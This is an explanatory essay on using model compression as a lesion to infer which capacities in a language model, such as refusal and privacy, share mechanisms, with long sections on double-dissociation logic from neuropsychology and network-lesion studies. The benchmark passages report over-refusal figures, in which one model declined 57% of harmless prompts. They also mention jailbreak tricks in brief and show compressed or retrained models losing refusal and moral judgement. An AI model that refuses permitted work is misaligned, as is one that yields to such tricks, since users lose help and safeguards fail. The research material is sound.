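# Compression as a lesion: can damage to a language model show which alignment capacities share mechanisms?

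## What does it mean to use compression as a lesion?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Model compression means shrinking such a network after training so that it needs less memory or runs faster, usually with some loss of quality. Engineers do it to fit models onto phones, laptops and cheaper servers. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compare compression methods in *UNICOMP*. They took Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion learned numbers, and stored most of those numbers in 4 bits each. This shrank the model from 14.96 to 5.40 gigabytes.

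Compression also damages a language model, because it discards some of the numbers set during training or makes them less precise. The losses are uneven. A compressed model may recall facts almost as well as before but be easier to talk into something dangerous. Neuropsychologists have long used uneven losses like these to study the brain. They call damage to part of a brain a lesion, and use its effects to infer what that part contributed. Compression might be used the same way. If it hurts refusal, privacy, fairness and robustness by different amounts, the differences might show which of these abilities depend on the same mechanisms inside the model.

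### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which training adjusts whenever the network makes mistakes. The units sit in layers, and each layer turns the information from the previous one into something more abstract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and whose deeper layers detect faces.

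Activations are the numbers that the units pass along while the model works on a prompt. They change with every word, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next once training has ended. Compression mostly alters the weights, but the model's behaviour depends on the activations those weights produce, so a researcher can look for damage in either.

### Four ways to compress a model

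Quantization stores the weights, and sometimes the activations, at lower numerical precision. A number that took 16 or 32 bits now takes 8, 4 or 2, so values that differed slightly become identical.

Pruning sets selected weights to zero or removes whole components, such as units or layers. Von Rad and colleagues pruned half of the weights in their test models.

A model stores its weights in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Low-rank factorization replaces one large matrix with the product of two smaller ones. A matrix with *n* rows and *m* columns holds *n* × *m* numbers, while the two replacements together hold *r* × (*n* + *m*), where *r* is the rank, which the engineer chooses. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 512, this reduces about 16.8 million numbers to 4.2 million.

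Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", fits the idea of a lesion only when the student is made from the teacher itself. Von Rad and colleagues included only students derived this way, for instance by cutting away half of a Llama model and training the remainder to match the original. A student that began as an unrelated small network never had the teacher's weights, so its weaknesses are little evidence of what each part of the teacher did.

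Each compression method has a typical drawback. The survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy suffers when quantization goes to very low precision, when pruning removes whole structures or when low-rank approximation uses too small a rank, and that distilled models may fall short on complex reasoning. This variety is encouraging for the use of compression as a lesion, because the approach needs several kinds of damage that do not all have the same effect. Engineers also combine the methods, as *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes, but the effects of a combination are harder to interpret because two kinds of damage occur together.

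### Four capacities and how benchmarks score them

Here, a capacity is something a model can do that a benchmark, or standardized test, measures. Researchers who study compression take most of their tests from two collections of benchmarks. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight angles, including privacy, fairness and several kinds of robustness. *TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. The labels on these tests cover more than a reader would guess.

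**Refusal** is declining a harmful request. Testers measure it by counting how many harmful prompts the model declines. Many benchmarks group it under "safety" with jailbreak resistance and over-refusal. Jailbreak resistance is whether the model still declines when the prompt uses a trick, such as replacing letters with symbols. Over-refusal is declining harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama2-7b, an older Meta model, declined 57% of the harmless prompts in one over-refusal test, according to the TrustLLM project's website. Von Rad and colleagues average all three measures into one safety score, which can hide a large drop in one of them. One distilled Llama model kept 86% of its original safety score even though its refusal of misuse prompts had fallen from 87% to 36%, because its jailbreak score held steady and its over-refusal score improved.

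**Privacy** covers two different failures. A model can recite personal data that it memorized in training, or it can disclose details that somebody gave it earlier in a conversation. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025), a study of low-rank factorization, tested both. The first test used the Enron corpus, a public archive of over 600,000 company emails. It gave the model the 50, 100 or 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) that come before an email address in the archive and checked whether the model produced the address. The second test put names, phone numbers and social security numbers into the prompt and then asked for them back. Low-rank factorization improved the first score and, in most settings, worsened the second. This is not very surprising, because a model can pass the first test by forgetting its training data, but to pass the second it has to withhold information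 that is in its prompt.

**Fairness** also has two main parts. The first is agreement with stereotypes. Wang and colleagues measured how often models agreed with statements on 16 stereotype topics about 24 demographic groups. The second is unequal prediction across groups. Asante and colleagues had models predict from census-style records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and compared the predictions by race, sex and age. Their simplest measure is the demographic parity difference, the gap between groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction. If a model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 20% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. A second measure, the equalized odds difference, also uses people's true incomes. It is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the share of high earners the model correctly identifies and the other in the share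 of low earners it mistakes for high earners. Both measures are awkward for studying damage because a model so broken that it gives everybody the same answer gets a perfect score.

**Robustness** means stable answers to perturbed or unfamiliar input. The usual perturbation test changes the wording of ordinary questions in ways that mostly keep the meaning, then measures how far accuracy falls. A fall from 90% to 70% is a drop of 20 points, and a smaller drop counts as more robust. Damage can also make a model look more robust on this test, because a model that was already guessing on the original questions has little accuracy left to lose. To test unfamiliar input, Wang and colleagues rewrote prompts in a Shakespearean style and asked about events after the models' training data ended.

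The four labels overlap regardless of compression. TrustLLM scores many of its tasks by how often a model refuses to answer, and such tasks appear under all four labels: misuse prompts under safety, questions that invite a stereotype under fairness, requests for private information under privacy, and the detection of out-of-scope requests under robustness. Damage to refusal alone could therefore lower some scores under every label. Inferring anything about a model's internal mechanisms from these scores requires the individual test results, because the headline figures may mislead.

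### What two capacities might share

Two capacities share a mechanism if some of the same weights or activations causally contribute to both. A unit might be active every time the model refuses without helping to cause the refusal. Finding out whether it contributes requires interfering with it and checking whether refusal changes.

Researchers already make such lesions deliberately in language models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a procedure that sets the top-ranked 1% of the weights in a single matrix to zero, one matrix at a time, which yields 288 lesions in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) argues for this approach in models whose activations can predict human brain activity. If disrupting a particular set of weights makes the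 predictions fail systematically, then the predictions relied on those weights, and the match is more than a correlation. The paper's claim does not imply that brains and language models run the same algorithm.

Capacities can share mechanisms to different degrees. Two capacities could use all the same weights, in which case any damage to one would affect the other, or entirely separate weights, in which case a sufficiently precise lesion could abolish either and leave the other intact. The four capacities here must overlap somewhat, because all of them require the model to read a prompt and compose a reply, but they differ enough in content that complete overlap would be strange. The open question is how much they share beyond general competence with language. For example, a model might use one set of weights to recognize a request for a weapon and another to recognize a request for someone's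 phone number, with both feeding into a common step that produces the words of a refusal. Refusal and privacy would then partly overlap, and the effects of a lesion would depend on which step it damaged.

If two capacities share weights, damaging or repairing one will tend to affect the other. Suppose a company compresses a chat model, finds that it refuses less often, and trains it further on examples of good refusals. If the model's ability to protect privacy depends on some of the same weights, the extra training may also restore or disrupt that ability. If the two capacities are separate, the company has to test and repair each on its own, because a good result on one doesn't show that the other is intact.

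Further training can have effects far from its target. Asante and colleagues tested a seven-billion-weight Llama-2 model before and after training it on mathematics, asking it to make moral judgements under instructions designed to corrupt its answers. The model called 10.2% of the immoral acts "not wrong" before the mathematics training and 91.8% afterwards. This side effect is striking, but it is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Such training can change weights throughout the network, and the changes that taught the model mathematics may not be the ones that spoiled its moral judgements.

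### The proposed inference

The reasoning comes from the study of people with brain damage. A stroke may leave one patient unable to do something that another patient, with damage elsewhere, still does well, and from such cases neuropsychologists work out which abilities depend on common parts of the brain. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) connects patients and models directly. It proposes to compare the deficits of a deliberately damaged model with those of stroke patients, and to use the comparison to pick out layers that engineers could safely prune or quantize. That is an argument from lesions to compression. The proposal examined here goes the other way, from the effects of compression to the organisation of the model, in four steps:

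1. Compress one model in several ways, so that each compressed copy carries a different kind of damage.
2. Score every copy, and the original, on each capacity separately. An overall score will not do, because, as *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) points out, it can hold steady while individual capabilities change.
3. Express each score as a percentage of the original model's score, and compare the losses across capacities and methods.
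4. Infer the internal organisation. Capacities that fall together probably share a mechanism, and capacities that fall separately probably do not.

The method is attractive because its first three steps take little extra work. Engineers already compress models, and benchmark studies publish the scores. Von Rad and colleagues, for example, tested seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets for reasons unrelated to lesions.

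Some researchers already take the fourth step. Asante and colleagues found that their factorized models gave away more personal details than the original when asked directly, but in some cases slightly fewer when the prompt contained examples of a model doing so. They attribute the extra leaks to damage to one mechanism, refusal, and the reduction to damage to another, instruction following, because the models copied the bad examples less faithfully. This explanation is reasonable, and they add a mathematical argument that factorization can remove part of the signal that triggers a refusal. But they did not measure that signal in the compressed models, so their explanation of the leaks still rests mainly on benchmark scores.

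A small table shows the kind of result that would make the inference tempting. **The numbers are invented.**

| Copy of the model | Refusal score retained | Privacy score retained |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed by method A | 60% | 95% |
| Compressed by method B | 96% | 58% |

Method A damages refusal but barely affects privacy, while method B does the reverse. If both capacities depended on exactly the same weights, it would be hard to explain either result, let alone both, so the table suggests that refusal and privacy have at least partly separate mechanisms. If the rows had instead read 60% and 62%, and 58% and 61%, they would have suggested a shared mechanism, although a model that had become worse at reading prompts would produce the same figures. Neuropsychologists call the pattern in the table a double dissociation, and they have argued for decades about how much it proves.

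## What does a double dissociation show?

A double dissociation is good evidence that two tasks depend on at least partly different things, but it does not prove that each task has its own mechanism. How much more it shows depends on which scores a researcher compares and how damage can affect them.

### Why one dissociation is not enough

Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in a 1955 review article on physiological psychology. The philosopher Martin Davies reconstructs Teuber's reasoning in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber wanted to know whether the temporal lobes are specialized for this. One way to check is to test another sense, such as touch. If a patient with temporal damage can still tell objects apart by touch, the damage has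 produced a dissociation. This suggests, but does not prove, that the temporal lobes serve sight and not touch.

Teuber thought this conclusion was premature. Both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with sight being more vulnerable to damage. He had read Karl Lashley's work on rats, which showed how this could happen. A rat's memory of a complex maze suffered badly once Lashley had destroyed more than 15% of its cortex, wherever the damage was. Its memory of a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore fail in the complex maze and succeed in the simpler one, but this would not show that simple mazes have their own brain area.

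Teuber proposed looking for a second patient with damage elsewhere and the opposite problem, who could discriminate well by sight but poorly by touch. If sight were merely the more fragile ability, anyone who had become worse at discriminating by touch should also have become worse at it by sight. He called the two cases together a double dissociation and wrote that "conclusive proof" required one.

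Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped the definition's requirement that the two lesions be in different places. For them, a double dissociation is a pattern in test scores, and they use it to draw conclusions about components of the mind, wherever those are in the brain.

### HM and KF

The best-known example comes from research on memory. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that information reaches long-term memory through a short-term store, which holds, for example, a phone number while someone dials it. On this model, long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs, plus something more.

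The patient HM, Henry Molaison, fitted the model. He had severe epilepsy that drugs could not control, so a surgeon, William Scoville, removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* reports that the seizures eased and that Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but could still hold information in mind for about 30 seconds. His digit span, the longest list of digits he could repeat, was six forwards and five backwards, which is normal. The operation seemed to have removed the "something more" and left the short-term store intact.

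KF did not fit, because his short-term memory was impaired but his long-term learning was normal. A head injury had damaged his left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) reports that when he heard two digits he could recall only the first, and that he also did badly with letters and words. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested to Tim Shallice that KF's short-term memory was impaired and his long-term memory intact, he told her it was theoretically impossible. *Fractionation of human memory* describes other patients with left-hemisphere damage who could sometimes repeat no more than two digits of a telephone number but had normal long-term memory.

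KF's case contradicted the model directly, because a damaged short-term store should have deprived long-term memory of new information. HM's case ruled out the reply that repeating digits is the harder task and so the first to fail. Together, the two cases persuaded researchers that information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store used for repeating digits.

A single patient can be enough to refute a theory if he does something the theory rules out. A man known as GR, who had a missile wound to the left side of his brain, read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". According to theories of the time, a reader must turn print into sound before reaching its meaning. GR had plainly not recovered the sound of "guilty", but he had come near its meaning. Researchers who have only two sets of scores, and no theory that makes such a definite prediction, need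 to rely much more on the double dissociation itself.

### What the inference assumes

Cognitive neuropsychologists make three assumptions when they use a patient's losses to infer how the normal mind works. The first, modularity, is that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. The second, subtractivity, is that damage can remove or impair these components but cannot add new ones, so whatever still works does so as it did before. The third, universality, is that everyone's mind has the same components to begin with. Without universality, HM and KF might simply have had different components before their injuries. Compressed copies of one language model satisfy this third assumption because they all start from the same weights.

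Subtractivity is the most doubtful of the three. It can still hold when a patient learns to do an old task in a new way, provided the new way uses only components that were there before. But such workarounds can still mislead. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Nick Chater imagines two injured people who try to write on a blackboard and pick fruit. Both tasks normally use the legs and the right hand. One person hurts the right hand, picks fruit with the left, and cannot write. The other hurts a leg, sits on a chair to write, and cannot reach the fruit. This is a double dissociation between two tasks that healthy people perform with the same limbs, and it arises entirely from differences in which workarounds are available.

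A damaged part can also disrupt intact ones. In *Cognitive Neuropsychology and Computational Modelling*, Humphreys, Heinke and Yoon discuss visual apraxia, a disorder in which patients recognize an object but cannot show by gesture how to use it, even though they can make the gesture when they hear the object's name. Suppose there are two routes from seeing an object to acting on it, one direct and one through knowledge of what the object is. If injury had simply deleted the direct route, patients should still have been able to gesture using the other. The researchers propose that the damaged route still sends signals, which are noisy enough to disrupt the healthy one. If so, a patient might do better with no direct route at all. This possibility matters for quantization, which makes weights less precise without removing them.

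These assumptions also explain why neuropsychologists put little weight on an association, in which two abilities fail together. The two abilities may share a component, but they may also rely on separate components that sit side by side in the brain, where one stroke destroys both. Teuber raised the broader possibility that any large lesion has a specific effect that depends on its location and a general effect that depends on its size. The general effect alone would lower many scores together. Max Coltheart, a founder of the field, acknowledged that if the components of the mind were intermingled throughout the brain, almost any injury would affect nearly all of them and the method would not work.

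### Opposite dissociations from one resource

Even two opposite dissociations can come from a single damaged system, as Shallice explained in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. The system can be thought of as having some amount of a resource that both tasks draw on, such as working units, and damage reduces that amount. A patient who can read common words but not rare ones has probably lost some of a resource that rare words need more of. Shallice called this kind of dissociation a resource artefact.

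With one patient, this is the familiar problem that one task may be harder than the other, but it is less obvious with two patients, so I use an example with invented numbers. Let *d* be the damage, from 0 for a healthy system to 1 for a destroyed one. The score on Task I stays at 100 until *d* passes 0.6, then drops sharply to 5 at *d* = 0.8. The score on Task II declines steadily and equals 100(1 − *d*).

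| Person | Damage *d* | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Patient A | 0.4 | 100 | 60 |
| Patient B | 0.8 | 5 | 20 |

Both patients rely on one system with one resource, and patient B has lost more of that resource than patient A. Patient A does much better on Task I than on Task II, and patient B does better on Task II than on Task I, because the two tasks' curves cross. A researcher who looked only at which task each patient did better on would report a double dissociation and might conclude that there are two systems.

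Patient B is worse than patient A at both tasks, including the one B supposedly does well, and this seems to be what has gone wrong.

### The crossover condition

Shallice's stricter condition compares the patients with each other on each task. Patient A must do significantly better than patient B on Task I, and patient B must do significantly better than patient A on Task II. When each patient also does better on a different task, the result is a crossover double dissociation. HM and KF appear to meet the condition comfortably, since HM could repeat six digits while KF struggled with two, and KF could learn new material but HM could not. The invented refusal and privacy scores in the previous section also meet the condition.

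A single resource cannot produce this pattern if having more of the resource never makes anybody worse at either task. To prove this, let *r* be the amount of the resource a patient has left, and let *f*(*r*) and *g*(*r*) be the patient's scores on Tasks I and II. By assumption, both functions are non-decreasing.

1. Suppose patient A beats patient B on Task I, so that *f*(*r*<sub>A</sub>) > *f*(*r*<sub>B</sub>).
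2. Then A must have more of the resource. If *r*<sub>A</sub> were equal to *r*<sub>B</sub> or smaller, *f*(*r*<sub>A</sub>) could not be the larger score, because *f* never falls as *r* grows.
3. But if *r*<sub>A</sub> > *r*<sub>B</sub>, then *g*(*r*<sub>A</sub>) is at least as large as *g*(*r*<sub>B</sub>), because *g* never falls either.
4. So patient B cannot beat patient A on Task II.

The shapes of the curves make no difference. They can have plateaus, cliffs and crossings, and the argument still holds.

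The inference from a crossover to more than one resource relies on two premises that can fail. The first is that the same two curves describe both patients, which is another form of the universality assumption. The second is that damage never improves a score. Many tests of human memory probably satisfy the second premise, but the Enron email test of privacy does not, because forgetting improves the score. When damage can improve a score, one resource can easily produce a crossover.

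Chance can also produce a double dissociation. A common requirement, called the classical one, is that each patient score in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. Suppose the normal range starts at 80 on both tasks. Patient A scores 95 on Task I and 79 on Task II, and patient B scores 60 and 81. Both patients meet the requirement, but their Task II scores differ by only two points. If their true scores on Task II are equal, B may just have more damage to a system that Task II hardly depends on over that range of damage. *Wanted*, a 2003 paper by John Crawford and colleagues, proposes calling a pattern a dissociation only if the patient's two scores differ significantly in a statistical test. This rule is sensible, but it only compares scores within one patient. To rule out the possibility that both tasks depend on a single resource, the differences *between* the patients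 must also be significant on both tasks.

### Tasks that share all their parts

Suppose the crossover is real and damage never helps. The tasks might still share every part they have. Imagine a system with two parts, whose working capacities are *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>. Each is 1 in a healthy person. Both tasks use both parts, in different proportions:

- Task I = 0.8*m*<sub>1</sub> + 0.2*m*<sub>2</sub>
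- Task II = 0.2*m*<sub>1</sub> + 0.8*m*<sub>2</sub>

Damage that cuts *m*<sub>1</sub> to 0.2 leaves Task I at 0.36 and Task II at 0.84, and damage that cuts *m*<sub>2</sub> to 0.2 instead reverses those scores. Each patient does much better than the other on one task, even though both tasks use both parts. Weights as close as 0.55 and 0.45 would still produce a crossover, with scores of 0.56 and 0.64, but the tests would have to be precise enough to detect it.

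The size of a dissociation doesn't always show how much the tasks share. It does in this example, because the parts add up. But a task can also depend on every one of its parts, so that a single failure stops it. Suppose each task takes 100 steps, all essential, and the tasks have 99 steps in common. Knocking out the one step that belongs only to Task I abolishes Task I and leaves Task II unimpaired. Chater makes this point with allergies. One person can safely eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can safely eat prawns but not peanuts. A scientist who knew nothing of anatomy might infer that separate digestive systems handle the two foods.

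A system may show a double dissociation without having discrete parts. Shallice gives the example of two people with blind patches in different places. One sees well at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other the reverse. This is a double dissociation, but the cells that handle those two positions belong to one continuous map, so it would be odd to call them separate systems.

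Therefore, if damage never improves a score, a crossover shows only that at least two things in the system can vary and that the two tasks depend on them differently. The tasks could share no parts, share nearly all of them, or use all the same parts in different proportions.

### Reversed association and state-trace plots

Some psychologists wanted a test with more explicit assumptions. In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. They also objected that the usual reasoning assumes each experimental condition affects only one process, which most psychologists no longer believed. They proposed looking instead for a reversed association, defined as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. A relation is nonmonotonic if it rises in some places and falls in others.

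*Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij, 2003) divides the definition into two findings. The scores on both tasks move in the same direction between one pair of conditions, and in opposite directions between another pair, which may share a condition with the first. The system with two shared parts shows both findings. A healthy person scores 1 on both tasks, while a patient with damage to *m*<sub>1</sub> scores 0.36 on Task I and 0.84 on Task II. Compared with that patient, one with damage to *m*<sub>2</sub> scores higher on Task I and lower on Task II.

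Both findings are needed because a single process can move two scores in opposite directions. A language model that becomes more willing to answer will score worse on refusal and better on over-refusal. A researcher who compared two models that differ in this way would see a crossover and might suspect two mechanisms. But a single process of this kind should always move the scores in opposite directions. If they sometimes move together, a single process cannot explain the results, as long as each score depends on it monotonically. Kadlec and van Rooij note that if the researcher already knows that both scores rise with the process, which is Shallice's condition, a crossover alone is enough to reject a single process.

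Kadlec and van Rooij also show that a reversed association can occur when one process completely determines the other, whereas Dunn and Kirsner held that it requires processes that vary independently. In Kadlec and van Rooij's example, the second process is *p*<sub>2</sub> = −*p*<sub>1</sub>², and one task's score is *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>. As *p*<sub>1</sub> increases, this score rises until *p*<sub>1</sub> reaches 0.5 and then falls. The other task's score depends only on *p*<sub>1</sub> and keeps rising, so the two scores rise together at first and then move in opposite directions. The example has two processes, but no one could damage one without changing the other.

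A state-trace plot, which Donald Bamber described in 1979, makes such patterns visible. Each condition or patient is one point, with the Task I score on one axis and the Task II score on the other. If a single underlying quantity explains both scores, changing it moves the point along a curve, so all the data should lie on that curve. If two quantities vary independently, the points can spread over an area.

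Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, prove that a set of scores is consistent with one quantity and two non-decreasing curves if and only if no pair of conditions shows a crossover, which is what they mean by a double dissociation. The proof above covers one direction. For the other, they construct the hidden quantity by adding each condition's two scores together. In the example of the resource artefact, the sums are 25 for patient B, 160 for patient A and 200 for the healthy person. As the sum rises, Task I goes from 5 to 100 to 100 and Task II from 20 to 60 to 100. Neither falls, so one quantity is enough. This always works without a crossover, because a condition with a higher sum and a lower score on one task would need a higher score on the other, and that would be a crossover. The two patients with damage to *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> have the same sum, 1.2,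 but different scores, so the construction fails for them.

Newell and Dunn's *Dimensions in data* (2008) recommended that psychologists adopt state-trace analysis widely, and suggested that many theories with several processes might then need re-examining. Stephens and colleagues later re-analysed 28 studies of how people learn categories, found that nearly all the plots followed a single monotonic curve, and concluded that many of the dissociations had disappeared. Ashby and Bamber object that these were single dissociations, which a monotonic curve permits, so the re-analysis could not have made them disappear. They are right, but the result is still useful, because a dissociation that fits on one monotonic curve gives no reason to posit a second varying quantity.

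A state-trace plot shows how many quantities vary, but it does not establish how many systems there are. Ashby and Bamber call a model a single system if changing any of its parameters changes the scores on both tasks or on neither, and they show that such a model can reproduce any scatter of points. For any pair of scores *x* and *y*, let the model's two parameters be their sum and their difference. Then *x* is half the sum plus half the difference, and *y* is half the sum minus half the difference. Changing either parameter alone changes both scores, so the model counts as one system. Models with several systems can also produce a single curve.

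Ashby and Bamber allow one exception. If one score changes while the other stays *exactly* the same, the plot contains a horizontal or vertical line, which their definition of a single system rules out. They warn that telling a flat line from a very slight slope would take a great deal of data. Their definition also seems to give the wrong result for the resource artefact. Task I stays at 100 while Task II falls from 100 to 60, so the plot has a flat stretch and the two tasks do not count as a single system, even though Task I may only have been too easy for mild damage to lower its score.

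### Inference to the best explanation

Some critics conclude that the method is broken. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett present a simulated network that produces double dissociations with only one mechanism. They offer it against what they describe as the conventional view, that double dissociations are almost irrefutable evidence of separate mental processes. Chater concludes that a double dissociation cannot, as an abstract principle, reliably reveal the structure of the mind. There are several counterexamples, and one is enough to refute the method if it rests on the rule that any double dissociation implies separate components.

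Davies replies that neuropsychologists never needed such a rule, because no science deduces its theories from its data. Researchers list the explanations they can think of, then ask which is most probable given all the evidence and which would explain the most. On this view a double dissociation, like other evidence, shifts support from one theory to another. The cases of HM and KF made a second route into long-term memory a much better explanation than the one-route model, which could not explain KF's case well, but they did not prove that the second route exists.

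He puts this in terms of probability. Let *T*<sub>1</sub> be the theory that one system performs both tasks, *T*<sub>2</sub> the theory that there are two, and *DD* the double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives

P(*T*<sub>2</sub> | *DD*) / P(*T*<sub>1</sub> | *DD*) = [P(*DD* | *T*<sub>2</sub>) / P(*DD* | *T*<sub>1</sub>)] × [P(*T*<sub>2</sub>) / P(*T*<sub>1</sub>)]

The left side is the odds in favour of two systems after seeing the evidence, and the last term is the odds before seeing it. The middle term, the likelihood ratio, measures how far the evidence should shift the odds. It is the probability of seeing a double dissociation if there are two systems, divided by the probability of seeing one if there is only a single system.

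Davies illustrates this with a cartoon brain that has just two locations. He supposes that if one system spread over the whole brain performs both tasks, a pair of patients will show a double dissociation with probability 0.001. If there are two systems, there is an even chance that both are also spread over the whole brain, in which case the probability is again 0.001. Otherwise each system has its own location, and two patients show a double dissociation with probability 0.1 if their lesions are in different places and never if they are in the same place. If the researcher does not know where the lesions are, and they are equally likely to be in the same place or different places, the probability given two systems is 0.0255. A double dissociation therefore favors two systems over one by a likelihood ratio of 25.5.

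This is a substantial shift, but it may not settle the matter. If earlier evidence favoured the one-system theory by 100 to 1, that theory would still be ahead by about 4 to 1 after the double dissociation.

If the two patients in the cartoon have damage in different places, the likelihood ratio rises to 50.5. So Teuber's original requirement of different lesion sites, which cognitive neuropsychologists had dropped, can strengthen the evidence. The gain depends on each system occupying the same location in both patients. If the locations were as likely to be swapped between patients as not, knowing the lesion sites would add nothing.

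Davies argues persuasively for how the inference should work, but is perhaps a little generous about how people used it. Teuber wrote of conclusive proof, and Shallice complained in 1988 that researchers had begun to treat explanations by separate subsystems "illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference". But Lawrence Weiskrantz had pointed out the logical gap in 1968, and later called the argument pragmatic and "no less valuable for that". Despite his examples, Chater also accepts that evidence from brain damage can constrain theories when researchers judge each case on its merits, which is close to what Davies recommends.

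Their remaining disagreement is largely about how often a single system would produce a double dissociation. The cartoon's likelihood ratio is large because Davies supposed that this would almost never happen, choosing a probability of 0.001 for illustration. If single systems often produced double dissociations, the ratio would shrink towards 1 and a double dissociation would be very weak evidence for separate systems. Researchers cannot estimate the frequency from patients, because nobody knows in advance how many systems a patient has, but they can estimate it by damaging artificial networks whose structure they built.

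## Can a network without separate parts produce a double dissociation?

It can, although some published examples are more convincing than others. Since the 1970s, researchers have damaged artificial neural networks to test whether a distributed network, in which many units each contribute a little to every output, can produce a double dissociation. Many of the double dissociations they found occurred because the networks were very small. Others do not depend on size, and the kind that matters most for compression can appear whenever a researcher compares two types of damage.

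### Wood's network and Shallice's reply

In one of the earliest of these studies, published in 1978, C. C. Wood made lesions in a simple neural network that James Anderson and colleagues had designed. Some pairs of lesions seemed to produce double dissociations, even though the network had no separate parts for separate tasks. Sartori reported a similar result in 1988.

Shallice was not persuaded. According to Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), the networks were so small that individual units were acting as modules. If a network has only a handful of units and one task depends mostly on one of them, removing that unit is much like removing a component. Shallice wrote in 1988 that nobody had yet shown a strong double dissociation from two lesions in "a properly distributed network". His reply was reasonable, but it left open how to tell whether a network was properly distributed.

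### Bullinaria and Chater's test

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater studied that problem in the 1990s. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, they started with small networks trained on two tasks and asked how the dissociations would change in more realistic networks. Their main study followed in 1995.

One of their tasks used strings of eight binary digits. The network had to reproduce each string, but flip the last three digits if the first four were 0000 or 1111. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 follow the main rule and 32 are exceptions. The task imitates English spelling, where most words with the same ending rhyme but a few, such as "pint", do not.

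Each network had one hidden layer, a layer of units between the input and the output. After training, Bullinaria and Chater damaged the networks by removing random hidden units, removing random connections, multiplying all the weights by a number below one, or adding random noise to the weights. Pruning resembles removing units or connections, and the rounding errors of quantization are a little like the added noise.

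All these types of damage had much the same effect, making the exceptions fail before the regular items. In small networks, some lesions did the opposite, so a researcher could produce a double dissociation by choosing the right pair of lesions. As Bullinaria and Chater added hidden units, these reversals disappeared and only a single dissociation remained. They concluded that a fully distributed network could produce single dissociations but not double ones.

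Regular items last longer under damage because of how the network learns. Bullinaria shows this with a network that learns to pronounce written words. Extra training on "dint" improves its pronunciation of "tint", because the same weight changes suit both words. Extra training on "pint" makes "tint" worse, and extra training on "comb" hardly affects it. Over a whole vocabulary, the weight changes for regular words add up, while those for irregular words partly cancel out. Frequent words also last longer, because training adjusts the weights for them more often.

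Each output unit adds up its inputs and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In Bullinaria's simulations, a unit that should output 1 counts as correct if its total is above 2.2, which gives an output above 0.9, and a unit that should output 0 counts as correct if its total is below −2.2. Training pushes the totals well beyond these thresholds, furthest for regular and frequent items. Damage tends to bring the totals back towards zero, so the items whose totals were closest to the thresholds fail first.

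Suppose damage shrinks every total to a fraction α of its original size. An item whose total was 10 fails when α drops below 0.22, and an item whose total was 4 fails below 0.55. No amount of damage can reverse this order. Because α is a single resource and a larger α never worsens a score, the proof in the previous section rules out a crossover.

### The contribution ratio

Random lesions do not shrink every total by exactly the same fraction. How far they depart from it depends on how evenly a unit's inputs share the work, which Bullinaria measures with a contribution ratio. Let *w*<sub>ij</sub> be the weight of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*, and let *a*<sub>j</sub> be the activation of unit *j* for some item. The contribution of *j* is *c*<sub>ij</sub> = *w*<sub>ij</sub>*a*<sub>j</sub>, and its ratio is

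*C*<sub>ij</sub> = *c*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> *c*<sub>ik</sub>

The denominator is the sum of all the inputs to unit *i*. The ratio can be greater than 1 because some inputs are positive and others negative. For example, if a unit has inputs of 8, −6 and 3, its total is 5 and the ratio for the largest input is 1.6. A lesion that removes this input changes the total to −3, which gives the opposite answer. If the same total comes from 100 inputs of 0.05 each, every ratio is 0.01, and a lesion has to remove 57 of them to bring the total below 2.2.

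Bullinaria compared 10,000 of these ratios from each of two networks trained on the same material, one with 30 hidden units and one with 100. Few were above 1 in the larger network, but many were far above 1 in the smaller one. Losing one unit in the smaller network could therefore ruin some items and spare others, almost regardless of how regular they were. When all the ratios are small, removing a random share of the inputs has nearly the same effect as multiplying every weight by α, which explains why the double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew.

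Bullinaria estimates that avoiding the problem takes tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires. Even that many units may not be enough, since a few of them could still contribute most of a total, so the ratios themselves are a better test than the number of units.

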